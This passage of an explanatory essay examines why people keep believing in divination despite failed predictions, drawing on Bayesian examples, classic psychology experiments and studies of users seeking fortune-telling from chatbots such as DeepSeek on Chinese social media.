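| 0.3 | 1.27 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 0 (excuse always applies) | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With a belief of 0.3 in the procedure, she would need about 134 answers, half of them wrong, to reach 0.11, which took twenty answers in the original example. The excuse greatly slows the loss of belief but stops it only in the bottom row, where a wrong answer is as likely from a reliable oracle as from a worthless one and so doesn't help her tell which one she has.

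The table also shows that an excuse for wrong answers weakens the evidence from right answers by the same amount. Someone who thinks she nearly always gets the procedure wrong has no reason to be impressed when an answer comes true, because a botched consultation could only have been right by luck.

### Excuses that cost nothing

People can avoid that effect by using the excuse only after a miss. If the woman counts each hit at full value and ignores each miss, ten hits and ten misses raise her belief from 0.95 to 0.9996. This uses the excuse twice, because the factor of 0.37 for a miss already allows for the chance that something went wrong with the consultation. Ignoring the miss may still feel reasonable, because a miss is evidence that something did go wrong.

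An excuse can legitimately cancel a miss if there is evidence for it apart from the miss itself. Suppose she finds her birth certificate and sees that she typed the wrong hour. She then knows the consultation was a bad one, so under the assumptions of the example, its failure is no evidence about the oracle. She would have had to disregard a correct prediction too. An Azande household could likewise have checked the age of its poison.

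Some methods come with an excuse for wrong answers that nobody can check. Hong and Zinin's *The Psychology and Social Dynamics of Fetal Sex Prognostication in China* describes a method from an 1888 manual for predicting a baby's sex. The practitioner writes the character for "horse" around a circle until the circle is full, then counts the characters. An odd number means a boy and an even number means a girl. According to the manual, the method is most accurate when the writer isn't thinking about the count, so anyone who gets a wrong answer can suspect that the thought of odd and even crossed their mind.

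An earlier Chinese physician, Wang Mengying, was more candid. After three decades of studying ways to tell a baby's sex from the mother's pulse, he wrote that all the schools were sometimes right and sometimes wrong. He reasoned that fixed methods can't capture every individual. That may well be true of medicine in general, but without a way to identify the unusual patients in advance, it can be used to excuse any failure.

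### Whether people do lose faith

People don't carry out these calculations, and several habits of thought could make their belief fall more slowly than it should. One is a preference for causes that work every time. Gershman cites an experiment by Laura Schulz and Jessica Sommerville in which four-year-olds saw a cause that produced its effect only some of the time. The children inferred that something hidden was blocking it, instead of accepting that it was unreliable. Adults seem to have the same tendency. People who think this way about an oracle would look for whatever interfered with it, and might never consider that its right and wrong answers came by chance. This comparison is a plausible guess, because the experiment did not involve oracles.

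Many people also underestimate how often chance alone gives the right answer. Hong reports that many Nuosu (a branch of the Yi people of southwest China) with little schooling rate a diviner who gets a baby's sex right half the time as mediocre to good. According to Hong and Zinin, even fairly well-educated people often call such a record "pretty good" and expect a random guesser to do substantially worse. Suppose the woman in the example remembered all ten hits and ten misses and made no excuse beyond the original one, but thought that guesses and botched consultations came out right only 30% of the time. Her belief would then fall from 0.95 to only about 0.84.

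Hong, however, cites research showing that people often give bad news more weight than good news when they form an impression of someone. If they judge oracles the same way, wrong answers should reduce belief more than they do in the example.

The Millerites, a nineteenth-century American religious movement, expected the world to end on a particular date. When it didn't, many members left in disillusionment, while others reinterpreted the prophecy and later formed the Seventh-day Adventist Church. Sociologists have described other groups whose faith survived a failed prophecy. But a dramatic failure that a whole community sees on the same day is very different from a wrong prediction about a phone call, which only one person may ever know about.

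*When Rituals Fail* argues that people revise their beliefs more often than anthropologists have tended to think, but that their doubts don't accumulate. They remember selectively and tell others less about failures than about successes. Each doubter may also think everyone else believes, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. If this is right, evidence about what people remember and report matters more than evidence about how well they reason.

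### How the misses disappear

Believers in divination accept that it sometimes fails. In *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices* (2021), Hong and Henrich report four months of fieldwork among the Yi and the Wa, two farming peoples of southwest China. Of the 76 villagers they interviewed, 96% said some diviners were better than others. They asked 47 Yi adults how often divination or magic works, and the average answer was 64% of the time. Most (83%) gave a figure above half, and 9% said it never works. The answers did not vary with schooling. Villagers compared diviners to doctors, who also get some diagnoses wrong.

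An estimate of 64% means that people notice some misses, but it doesn't show whether they notice all of them. Villagers mostly consulted diviners about illness, and many illnesses pass on their own, so the true rate of apparent success is unknown. The question covered magic as well as divination. The interviewer was an outsider, a Han Chinese researcher from the United States, so people may have sounded more sceptical than they were.

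One Yi procedure shows how people can disregard an unwelcome result. To cure an illness, a diviner stirs egg yolk into water and reads the bubbles to decide which animal the family should sacrifice. A doubtful client can take the proposal to a second diviner, who burns a sheep's shoulder blade and reads the cracks. If the cracks are unfavourable, the client starts again and continues until a favourable sign appears. The check is meant seriously, but it can end only in agreement, so every sacrifice that goes through it has been confirmed.

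Hong and Henrich then built a computer simulation to test how unreported failures affect belief across a population. Each simulated person starts with an expectation about a method and revises it after hearing reports from the previous generation, watching who uses the method, and trying it personally. In the main runs, the method's true success rate was 10%. Belief in the method was higher in populations that left out 30% of failures than in those that reported every failure, and higher still in those that left out 60%. Leaving out failures raises the apparent success rate. If people report every success but leave out 60% of the failures, a method that works 10% of the time appears to work about 22% of the time.

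The simulation also produced too much belief even when no reports were missing. Average belief settled at 34% when people began with a strong expectation that the method worked, and at 11% when that expectation was weak. Each new generation started again from the same initial expectation, so nobody inherited the full experience of the people before them.

Watching others consult an oracle was also misleading when the possible benefit was large compared with the price. If a correct answer is worth ten times the price of a consultation, consulting the oracle makes sense as long as it has more than a 10% chance of being right. An onlooker may mistake the decision to consult it for confidence in its answers. Asking a free chatbot takes only a minute or two of typing, so a friend's use of one for predictions is very weak evidence that the friend believes them, and even weaker evidence that they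 are true.

A simulation can show what would happen if people left out their failures, but not whether they do. Checking that is easier with predictions whose success rate by chance is known. Folk predictions of a baby's sex are one example, because about half of all babies are boys and no traditional method that researchers have tested does much better than guessing. Hong and Zinin searched four kinds of historical Chinese text (inscriptions on oracle bones, official dynastic histories, encyclopedias and local gazetteers) and found 114 predictions of a baby's sex with a recorded outcome. Over 90% were recorded as correct.

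A method no better than a coin toss would appear to be right 90% of the time if writers left out eight of every nine failures. Hong and Zinin estimate that about 90% of failed divinations are either missing from the records or rewritten as successes. Some Chinese scholars suspected such omissions centuries ago. In the twelfth century Lü Zuqian wondered why a famous chronicle covering 222 years contained so few divinations, all of them impressive. He reckoned that people had made tens of thousands in that time and that the author had kept only a few dozen that came true. In the seventeenth century Xiong Bolong complained that dream interpreters talk about their successes but "do not talk about the cases where their predictions failed".

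A sceptic might give an oracle only a 5% chance of being reliable. If they then read of ten successes and one failure, and took that to be the complete record, they would end up about 72% sure the oracle was reliable, using the figures in the worked example.

These texts are better evidence about what people wrote down than about what they remembered. Many of the stories are legends. In one, a diviner foretells that an official's wife will have a son who will govern the same district and die on a certain terrace. The writer probably told the story to show the power of fate, and may have invented the prediction afterwards. Hong's fieldwork among the Nuosu provides some evidence about memory. When he asked people to recall predictions of a baby's sex, about 90% of the predictions they reported had been correct, and interviews suggested that memory was at least partly responsible. Some people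 knew that they remembered successes better, but they rarely allowed for this when judging other people's stories.

The same pattern appears among modern shoppers, who have easy access to contrary evidence. In *Reporting Bias Inflates the Reputation of Medical Treatments*, de Barra compared clinical trial results with 1,675 Amazon reviews of three conventional health products, two that lower cholesterol and one weight-loss drug. Where reviewers gave figures, de Barra compared their change from before to after treatment with the same change in the trials. Both measurements therefore included placebo effects and any improvement that would have happened anyway.

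| Product | Average cholesterol change in reviews | Average cholesterol change in trials |
|---|---|---|
| Benecol | −45 mg/dl | −14 mg/dl |
| CholestOff | −30 mg/dl | −13 mg/dl |

Reviewers of the weight-loss drug orlistat also reported significantly greater losses than trial participants. De Barra then compared this exaggeration with each product's own effect, measured as the difference between treated and untreated patients in the trials. The exaggeration was about three times as large as the effect for CholestOff, four times for orlistat and six times for Benecol. All three products work to some degree, but their effects don't account for most of their good reputation in the reviews.

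De Barra argues that the gap arises because people with good results are more likely to write about them. The 79 reviews whose writers mentioned telling or advising other people about the product rated it about half a star higher than the rest, which suggests that satisfied customers also talk more offline. Other causes might account for part of the gap. People who buy a product online differ from people who join a trial, and some reviewers may have changed their diet at the same time or misremembered their earlier test results. Checks for fake reviews found few or none. De Barra chose the three products because they had many reviews with usable numbers, so the gap might be larger or smaller for other products.

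A person deciding whether to trust a chatbot's predictions faces a collection of other people's stories similar to the one about cholesterol tablets. In a study of chatbot fortune-telling, Li and colleagues list selective recall of successes among the things that can make divination credible. Omitting wrong predictions differs from excusing them because it keeps other people from learning about them. A woman who explains away a wrong prediction still knows that it happened and can reconsider it after the tenth, but someone who reads only her posts about the correct ones can't.

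## Why a vague or random answer seems to fit

People often decide that a reading is accurate before anything it predicts could have happened. Suppose the chatbot that promises a call by Friday first tells the woman who asked that she hides her worries from other people and has lately doubted an important decision. She recognizes herself in both statements, so she already counts two hits when she reaches the prediction. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect, the tendency to accept a general description as an accurate account of oneself.

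### One sketch for 39 students

The classic demonstration comes from psychologist Bertram Forer's *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). Forer gave the 39 students in his introductory class a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading and ambitions. A week later he handed each of them a typed personality sketch with the student's name on it. All the sketches were identical. Forer had taken most of the 13 statements from a newsstand astrology book. One statement was "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself."

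The students rated the sketch on a scale from 0 to 5 for how well it revealed their basic characteristics. The average was 4.26, and only five students gave it less than 4. They rated the questionnaire slightly higher, at 4.31.

The participants were mostly right that the statements described them. On average they marked about ten of the 13 as true, and 38 of the 39 agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves. But they mistakenly treated this as evidence that the questionnaire worked. A true statement supports a method only if a worthless method would have been less likely to produce it. When 38 people in 39 accept a statement that wasn't written for them, one person's agreement can multiply the odds that the test works by at most 39/38, or about 1.03. Agreement with ten independent statements of this kind would raise a sceptic's belief in the test from 5% to about 6%.

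Disagreeing with statements in the sketch did little to lower students' opinion of the questionnaire. The most critical student accepted five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4. Forer found no significant relation between the number of statements students accepted and their rating of the questionnaire. He concluded that minimal agreement was enough for students to approve of the questionnaire as a whole.

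Three weeks after revealing the trick, he asked 32 of the students to recall their ratings. Of the 16 who had given the sketch a 5, half remembered doing so and the rest recalled a lower rating. People who believed a reading may therefore later remember having doubted it from the start.

The experiment involved only one class, whose own teacher had devised the questionnaire. Every student got the same treatment, so the results can't show how much the teacher's authority or the name at the top of the page contributed.

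### Advice from a table of random numbers

Forer's statements described most people, but the sociologist Harold Garfinkel used answers that had no connection with the question. He described the experiment in a 1959 conference paper, *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures*, and published it in his 1967 book *Studies in Ethnomethodology*.

Garfinkel recruited ten undergraduates by telling them that psychiatrists were exploring new ways to give advice. Each student explained a personal problem over an intercom to a "counsellor" in the next room, then asked at least ten yes-or-no questions. After each reply, the student unplugged the intercom and recorded a comment on the answer. The counsellor was an experimenter reading out answers chosen beforehand from a table of random numbers.

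Garfinkel printed two of the conversations in full, and their first nine answers are identical. The table paraphrases the questions.

| Answer | Jewish student dating a gentile girl | Student struggling with physics |
|---|---|---|
| No | Should I keep dating her? | Should I switch to mathematics? |
| Yes | Should I talk to my father again? | Could I get a physics degree? |
| Yes | Should I still date her if he agrees but seems unhappy? | Could I improve my study habits? |
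| Yes | Should my mother find out what he really thinks? | Do I have enough incentive? |
| No | Should I tell her about the trouble at home? | Could I study at home? |
| No | If we marry, should I ask her to convert? | Should I study at school every evening? |
| Yes | Should we raise our children in a neutral religion? | Should I study in the campus library? |
| No | Should we move away from our parents? | Can I develop good enough study habits? |
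| No | Should we tell our children about the difference, or hide it? | Can I still get a physics degree? |

Both students took the answers as advice about their own problems. The first answer was that the Jewish student should stop dating the girl, and the third was that he should continue even if his father was unhappy. He was surprised and suggested the counsellor might not know what his father was like. His ninth question offered two options, so "no" didn't answer it. He agreed with the answer anyway and took it to mean that the children should know. At the end he said the answers "had a lot of meaning to me".

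The counsellor told the physics student that he could get his degree and later that he couldn't. The student had set up this reversal himself by asking, after the counsellor said that he couldn't develop good enough study habits, whether he could still get the degree on that basis. The second "no" then seemed to follow from the first. He concluded that it would be rather foolish to go on working towards a degree.

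Garfinkel reported that when answers conflicted, students supposed the counsellor had learned more in the meantime, changed his mind or didn't know enough about the problem. Sometimes they blamed their own wording. If an answer was unclear, they waited for later ones to explain it. Garfinkel called this the "documentary method of interpretation", a term he took from the sociologist Karl Mannheim. People treat each answer as evidence of an underlying pattern, and they use that pattern to decide what each answer means.

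Some students suspected a trick but were reluctant to act on it. Their suspicion tended to fade when an answer made sense, especially if it matched what they already thought or wanted to do. When they learned about the deception, all of them were surprised at how much of the advice they had supplied themselves.

The experiment shows that people can turn random answers into advice, but not how readily they do so in ordinary life. Asking for a comment after every answer encouraged the students to interpret it. They also had good reason to think that a person had listened to them, and it is sensible to look for an explanation when someone who has listened says something odd. No comparison group received considered answers, so the experiment can't show whether students would have found those more helpful. It also doesn't show whether any students acted on the advice.

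### Made-up predictions from an "AI"

An early experiment on people's belief in an AI's predictions about them combined elements of both designs. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024), 238 people completed sham astrology and personality assessments, then played an investment game with imaginary money. Each player then read three predictions about their future investing, supposedly from an AI, astrology and personality psychology. The researchers had written all the predictions in advance. They randomly gave half the players favourable ones, for example that they would invest rationally and earn more, and the other half unfavourable ones.

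People rated each prediction on scales from 1 to 7. The reference group in the analysis, women with a bachelor's degree who got a favourable prediction from the AI, had an estimated validity rating of 5.10. Astrology scored 0.66 points lower than the AI, and personality psychology scored about the same as the AI. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 points lower than favourable ones, whatever the source. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a thesis that uses the same data, reports that favourable predictions also seemed 42% more personal, although neither version was about anyone in particular.

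People who believed the astrological prediction also tended to believe the AI's, as did people who believed more in the paranormal. A person 20 points higher (one standard deviation) on an 80-point scale of paranormal belief rated the AI's prediction about 0.4 points more valid. Lee and colleagues, who call belief in AI predictions a "rational superstition", found no clear evidence that analytical thinkers rated the AI's prediction any differently.

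That description goes further than the results support. Each person rated three predictions that were all favourable or all unfavourable, which alone could make the ratings rise and fall together. Someone who had just played ten rounds of a computer game could also reasonably suppose that an AI had analysed their choices, whereas a star sign contains no information about those choices. The texts were fixed and nobody could reply to them, so the experiment mainly measures the effect of a label. It can't show how people respond to a reading a chatbot has written for them.

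### When the description is partly true

A chatbot's description of a user can contain real information, which makes the Barnum effect harder to isolate. *Assessing Personality Using Zero-Shot Generative AI Scoring* had seven models score people's personalities from spoken thoughts and video diaries. The scores agreed with people's own questionnaire answers about as well as, or better than, the judgments of others who know them usually do. But Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, tested models on 555 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences and found limited accuracy, which longer extracts did not improve.

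*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment comparing a personality profile drawn from conversation with one from a standard questionnaire. Each of 33 people had 20 short chats with a model about topics such as travel plans and recent mistakes, then filled in the questionnaire. A second model scored the chats. The two sets of scores agreed only moderately, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.58, and differed significantly on agreeableness and extraversion. Yet people rated both profiles at about 4 out of 5 for accuracy, including on those two traits.

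This suggests that feeling accurately described is a poor guide to a profile's accuracy, since people did not rate either profile higher even where the two disagreed. But with only 33 people, the experiment could have missed a modest preference. Nobody rated a stranger's profile either, which would have shown how high a wrong one could score.

The impression can grow stronger the longer someone uses a chatbot. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people texted a chatbot for a month, exchanging an average of about 159 messages each. In a two-hour interview, they then examined what a model had inferred about their values and how well it could answer in their place. Thirteen left convinced that AI can understand human values. The model predicted their answers to a values questionnaire with moderate accuracy, though it overestimated how much they valued independence and underestimated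 how much they valued tradition. Participants checked the model's description against what they knew about themselves and accepted some of it, but objected when it made too much of something they had happened to mention or fell back on stereotypes.

### Who writes the connecting story

Garfinkel's students had to work out for themselves what a bare "yes" meant for their problem, as people do with a tarot card or a hexagram, one of the 64 six-line figures in the Chinese *Yijing*. A chatbot writes the interpretation itself. Three of the tarot users whom Prock and colleagues interviewed let the AI do all the interpreting and judged the cards for themselves only after reading its answer. Another worked out his own reading first and then compared it with the AI's, which lets him notice when the two disagree.

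The chatbot can also draw on what the user has told it. In one request that Li and colleagues collected from Chinese social media, the user gives their sex, birth details, birthplace and current home, then asks the model to "verify my life events in detail". The birth year reveals the user's age, and if the two places differ, the user has moved. A reply that the user left home in their youth to study or work would be a reasonable guess from these details, but it would seem to come from the birth chart.

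Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025), in *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, found that AI models were better than most laypeople and academic experts at predicting which answers on personality questionnaires go together. A user who mentions one habit therefore gives a model grounds for guessing others, even if the birth chart contains no information.

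### The risk of being specific

A specific claim is much easier to refute than a general one. Suppose a good oracle gets personal details right 95% of the time, and a worthless one guesses blindly. If a detail is true of only 5% of people, a hit multiplies the odds that the oracle is good by 19, and a miss divides them by 19. One miss would lower a believer's confidence from 95% to 50%, and one hit would raise a sceptic's from 5% to 50%. A hit on Forer's statement about self-criticism would have barely changed the odds.

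A correct detail is much weaker evidence for the chart if the model could have guessed it from the request. If a model that ignored the chart would still be right 80% of the time, a correct answer multiplies the odds in favour of the chart by only about 1.2. The user may not realise that the model could have guessed, especially if she gave the information weeks earlier and the chatbot saved it.

Long readings also weaken the test. If a reply contains twelve independent claims that are each true of one person in ten, the chance that at least one is right is 72%. On average nearly eleven will be wrong, and a user who overlooks those will be impressed by a result that was likely by chance. Some claims only sound specific. Another request in Li and colleagues' collection asks for evidence of past lives on the user's present body. Nearly everyone has a mole or a scar somewhere, so an answer that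 mentions one is unlikely to be wrong.

Experiments on charity appeals give some evidence that wrong personal details make a message less persuasive. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared appeals tailored to the recipient, generic appeals, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person. The wrongly tailored appeals did worse than the generic ones in both of its studies, while correctly tailored appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one. A bad guess may therefore hurt a fortune-telling chatbot more than a good guess helps it, although a chatbot user, unlike someone reading a charity appeal, can correct the mistake and ask for a new reading.

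The evidence that a personal story is easier to accept is mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews studies in which messages tailored to people's personality or values were more persuasive, and large studies in which tailoring gained little over a good generic message. It also cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional style changed people's trust but did not consistently change how much they gave to charity. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026), people rated individual messages encouraging exercise no higher when a model had adapted them to the reader's personality. But those who had seen more of the adapted messages had a different overall impression of them. If the same holds for readings, familiarity might matter more than how well any single sentence fits the person.

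None of these experiments separates the effect of the birth chart from the effect of the storytelling. To test this, researchers could give each person two readings by the same model, one based on their own chart and one on a stranger's, with the same personal background supplied for both. If the chart adds nothing, people should pick out their own reading about half the time, however accurate both readings feel.

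## What users say when a chatbot's fortune-telling fails

The largest record of how people talk about a chatbot's right and wrong predictions comes from Xiaohongshu (RedNote), a Chinese social media platform. Li and colleagues searched it for "DeepSeek Xuanxue" and collected 232 posts and 23,340 comments published up to 10 April 2025. *Xuanxue* was once the name of a school of Chinese philosophy, but young people now use it for anything mystical, partly because the platform's filters often flag plainer words such as "fortune-telling" as superstition. The researchers also interviewed 26 users and six professional diviners.

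### How many believed

Li and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, to sort the comments by topic and rate each writer's apparent belief in the readings on a five-point scale. As a check, two people coded 224 of the comments. Their agreement with each other was above 0.90 on kappa, a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. With the model added as a third coder, agreement was lower, though still above 0.60, so the totals are approximate.

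General fortune readings were the largest topic, with 6,307 entries. Romance had 3,411, jobs and exams 3,195, and video games 1,470. Many of the gamers wanted to know the exact minute to pay for a random draw that might contain a rare item. Another 5,763 entries were mostly too short to classify or off topic.

About 42.8% of the posts and comments expressed belief in the readings, more than twice the 17.8% that expressed disbelief. The remaining 39.5% were neutral or unclear.

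These figures describe people who post under a fortune-telling label, who are probably more trusting than chatbot users in general. Someone who thinks divination is nonsense has little reason to join such a thread, and the platform promotes posts that provoke strong reactions. Lee and colleagues found that people who believed astrological predictions also tended to believe an AI's, even after controlling for personality, education and general attitudes to AI. A label that attracts astrology enthusiasts may therefore also attract people who are more inclined to trust an AI's predictions.

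Some of the disbelief is also suspect, because human fortune-tellers advertise in the comments by criticising DeepSeek. One commenter wrote that "DS never got me right" and then praised a master whose predictions had all come true. Someone who writes this disbelieves the chatbot but is not sceptical of fortune-telling in general.

Commenters often expressed belief for reasons unrelated to a prediction coming true. One asked about future careers and was delighted that the answer listed finance, which the commenter was already studying.

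Lin and colleagues found more doubt in their 1,045 posts from Xiaohongshu and a second platform, Weibo. Two researchers coded the posts by hand and judged 36% sceptical, 28% trusting and 6% distrustful, while 29% expressed no view on credibility. A typical sceptical post asked, "Why do I feel like it's saying nice things on purpose?" Yet 61% of the posts were positive about chatbot fortune-telling overall and only 6% were negative, so many people evidently enjoy readings they partly doubt.

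The two studies are hard to compare because Lin and colleagues had a separate category for mild doubt, searched for several models by name, and left out the comment threads that make up nearly all of the larger collection. Neither study counted how many predictions came true, so neither can show how often belief survived a failure. Both are useful mainly as records of what users wrote when a reading was wrong.

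### Four excuses

Some users reported a failed prediction without explaining it. One complained on 8 April that DeepSeek had predicted a job offer by the 7th. Another had scored 566 in an exam after a prediction of 638. Other users explained what had gone wrong, mostly giving one of four reasons.

Some users blamed the prompt, the written instruction given to the model. When someone complained of vague lottery predictions, another user advised, "If the results are off, keep correcting and refining it."

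Others blamed a miscalculated birth chart. Converting a time of birth into the eight signs of Bazi requires calendar rules that models often get wrong. One user said that DeepSeek had arranged the chart "entirely wrong", that anyone with a little knowledge could see this, and that AI Bazi might mislead uninformed people. The user still took for granted that a correct chart would have been worth reading.

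Users also blamed the choice of model. One user, born on the boundary between two periods of the Chinese solar calendar, reported that Google's Gemini got the chart wrong and would not correct it, and that "Only GPT worked well." Another suggested that DeepSeek had learned only a small part of the formulas and would match most human masters once it learned the rest, an excuse no one can test until such a model exists.

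The last reason was that AI lacks spiritual power. A professional diviner told Li and colleagues that even a perfected model could replace only entry-level practitioners, because mastery takes an inborn gift. Diviners have a commercial motive for this view, but one ordinary user held it too. He said some people can see another person's energy field and AI "definitely can't".

Each of these reasons has a rough counterpart among the Azande explanations for a failed poison oracle.

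| Reason a chatbot reading failed | Nearest Azande explanation | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt was badly worded | Someone broke a taboo | Fix the wording in advance, then count hits and misses |
| The model miscalculated the birth chart | The collectors gathered the wrong creeper | Compare the chart with a reliable calendar |
| The user chose the wrong model | The poison was too old | Give several models the same dated questions and keep score |
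| AI lacks spiritual power | A witch or a ghost interfered | No known test |

The explanations in the bottom row match least closely. If a witch spoiled one consultation, the next might still go well, but if chatbots lack spiritual power, no chatbot can ever divine. The second explanation protects belief in divination by rejecting chatbots while leaving trust in human diviners intact.

The excuse that the birth chart was wrong is the most reasonable of the four, because a reading from a wrong chart isn't a fair test of Bazi. But some of the impressive readings presumably came from wrong charts too, and those readings aren't evidence for Bazi.

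### How failure becomes a lack of skill

People on Xiaohongshu treat chatbot fortune-telling as a skill they can improve. In most topics, 10% to 25% of the entries asked for, offered or discussed prompts. A typical request was "What is the input template for this?" Users who were impressed by their readings often posted their full prompts, and others tried them and reported back. Prompt-sharing was least common in comments advertising human diviners, which makes sense because diviners sell their methods.

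In the lottery discussion, after the advice to keep refining, a third user objected that asking for the exact winning numbers was unrealistic and proposed wording the prompt so that DeepSeek suggested combinations of tickets. The draw shows plainly whether predicted numbers are right, but a plan for choosing tickets can lose and still seem sensible, so the new prompt mainly made the answer harder to refute.

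Users have good reason to believe that wording matters for other tasks. Malefyt and Artz (2026), in *The Magical Power of Words in Large Language Models*, compare prompts to spells, whose success depends on the exact words. They recommend replacing "Tell me about marketing" with a request for three digital strategies for a small business in 200 words. They are right about that kind of task, because the model has plenty of text about marketing to draw on and the longer request narrows down which part to use. But the model has no information about whether a former partner will call, and no wording can make up for that. Someone who has learned at work that careful prompts get better answers is wrong to apply that lesson to fortune-telling.

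The comparison with spells also fits the excuses users make. *When Rituals Fail* quotes the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski on the Trobriand Islanders of Melanesia, who could blame a failed rite on a slip of memory in reciting the spell, a broken taboo or somebody else's counter-magic. Unlike a Trobriand magician, a chatbot user can check the exact words in the chat history, but this doesn't help much when nobody can say beforehand which wording is correct.

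Sharing prompts can make lucky guesses look like evidence that a prompt works. Suppose 100 users each write a prompt and try it on five yes-or-no questions. If every answer is a coin toss, about three of the prompts will produce five correct answers. Those three users can post their results, and other people will ask for their wording. When a shared prompt then fails for a newcomer, the newcomer can see that it worked for someone else and may conclude that the mistake was their own.

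### Asking again until the answer suits

Other users respond to an unwelcome answer by asking again, before any event can test it. *Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It* draws on 1,842 posts and other interactions from Chinese platforms, and on interviews with 22 users. A 52-year-old business owner said of unsatisfactory results, "I just make it tell again and again until I'm happy with it." A designer sometimes repeated a question until the answer felt "right", and an art student recalculated when a reading seemed slightly off. The interviews can't show how common the habit is, and only six of the 22 interviewees used these tools every week.

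If each reading has a 50% chance of being favourable, a user who asks up to three times has an 88% chance of getting at least one good answer, and a user who asks up to five times has a 97% chance. Someone who keeps asking until they get a good answer will always end with one, whatever is going to happen, so the final answer carries no information about the future. The same is true for a Yi client who repeats the shoulder-blade test until it turns out well, although each repeat requires more time and another bone.

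Asking a human fortune-teller repeatedly is awkward and expensive. One graduate student told Li and colleagues that with a person, she would worry about whether her question made sense and whether the practitioner was willing to answer it. DeepSeek is free for most users in China, and they can ask again without annoying anyone.

Many people who ask again want comfort, and a favourable answer gives them that as soon as they read it. If they then treat the answer as a forecast, it matters how they got it. Two interviewees in *Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It* praised AI for its neutrality, and one liked it because his own expectations didn't influence it. But a user who keeps rewording the question lets those expectations influence the answer again.

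Asking the same question repeatedly can also protect the chatbot's reputation. A user who has received both a yes and a no has one correct answer whatever happens, and may later remember that the model "said so the first time".

### The traffic tickets

The most striking success story in Li and colleagues' interviews came from a 24-year-old lawyer. Her boyfriend lived abroad, drove a lot and didn't know the local traffic rules well. He kept asking DeepSeek whether he had committed any violations that day, and each time he drew tarot cards himself and typed them in for it to interpret. Sometimes the answer was that he was fine, sometimes that the police might have spotted him but were too lazy to write a ticket, and sometimes that he was definitely getting one. She said the answers "almost always matched what actually happened", and the couple found the AI incredibly accurate.

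The answers varied but didn't contradict one another, because each was about a different day. But two of the three amounted to the same forecast, that the driver wouldn't get a ticket. That forecast is usually right, because even careless drivers don't get a ticket on most days they drive.

As an invented example, suppose he asked about 400 days and got a ticket on 20 of them, and DeepSeek predicted a ticket on 20 days chosen at random. On average, one of those 20 predictions would be right by chance.

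| | Ticket | No ticket |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek predicts a ticket | 1 | 19 |
| DeepSeek predicts no ticket | 19 | 361 |

The prediction matches the outcome on 362 of the 400 days, or 90.5% of the time, although it contains no information. Predicting "no ticket" every day would do better, at 95%. The useful test is how often DeepSeek was right when it predicted a ticket. In the table, 19 of those 20 predictions are wrong, but they are such a small part of the record that the overall impression is still excellent.

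The answer about lazy police is even harder to disprove than a plain "no ticket". If no ticket comes, he can't find out whether an officer saw him, and the story makes an uneventful day feel like a narrow escape that the cards revealed. A definite prediction of a ticket can't be disproved right away either, because a fine from a traffic camera can take weeks to arrive. The lawyer was also describing someone else's experience from memory, and she mentioned no written tally. DeepSeek may have had some skill if her boyfriend described his driving in the question, but then the information came from him and the cards added nothing.

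### How the Azande predictions fare

The history of the poison oracle suggested that chatbot users would blame the procedure for failures, and they often do, as the complaints about prompts and birth charts show. Li and colleagues observe that users doubted the model's ability to carry out the steps of a Bazi reading, but seldom doubted Bazi itself. One commenter, however, dismissed the readings as "just big-data analysis using Bazi as a pretext", which is close to saying that the model cannot know the future. Others questioned whether big data was enough to explain the readings, including one user whose reading mentioned a change of school in fourth grade. The evidence consists of examples, since nobody has counted how often users give each explanation.

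Users also replaced the instrument and kept the practice, again as the Azande did. When somebody hesitated after getting two different results from one birth chart, someone replied, "Try it again with GPT." In another 25 popular posts and 192 comments from April to December 2025, Li and colleagues found people comparing DeepSeek, Gemini, ChatGPT and the Chinese model Doubao more openly than before. People who gave up fortune-telling after a bad prediction probably stopped posting about it, so most of them are missing from this evidence.

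Users could doubt one model and still trust another. A post titled "I think Gemini is currently the most accurate" drew replies from people who preferred DeepSeek. In Lin and colleagues' collection, nearly a fifth of the posts discussed chatbot fortune-telling in general terms, and 30% of those compared models. The Azande also ranked their princes' oracles, but partly by whether later events had proved them right. The quoted comparisons of chatbots rest mainly on whether a description fits the user or the chart is correct, and neither shows that a model can predict anything.

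The remaining prediction, that people would keep believing despite contradictory answers, is partly wrong. Many users who asked the same question more than once and got different answers took this as a reason to disbelieve. One wrote, "Not accurate, three tries, three different answers." Another entered the same birth chart into two models, got completely different results and told people not to believe it.

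These users had found a good test. If a reliable oracle answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time and makes its errors independently, two of its answers to the same question will disagree only 9.5% of the time, compared with 50% for two coin tosses. A disagreement therefore multiplies the odds that the oracle is reliable rather than random by 0.19, which would lower a believer's confidence from 95% to 78%. An outright wrong answer would lower it further, but the user would have to wait until Friday for one, whereas a contradiction takes a minute to produce.

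Agreement between models is weak evidence that a forecast is right. One user was encouraged because DeepSeek, Doubao and Gemini gave roughly the same forecast for career and wealth. But the models were probably trained on many of the same texts about Bazi, and they can interpret a chart the same way without any information about the person's career. Repeated answers from a single model are weak evidence too. If a model with no ability to predict gives the same answer 90% of the time, a second matching answer barely changes the odds that the forecast is right.

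The Mambila of Cameroon divine by covering a spider's burrow with marked leaves and reading an answer from how the spider moves them. In *Professor Garfinkel Visits the Soothsayers*, Zeitlyn writes that their diviners take a contradiction as a sign that they have asked the wrong question and should explore new possibilities. Zeitlyn never heard anyone express doubt about divination itself during fieldwork.

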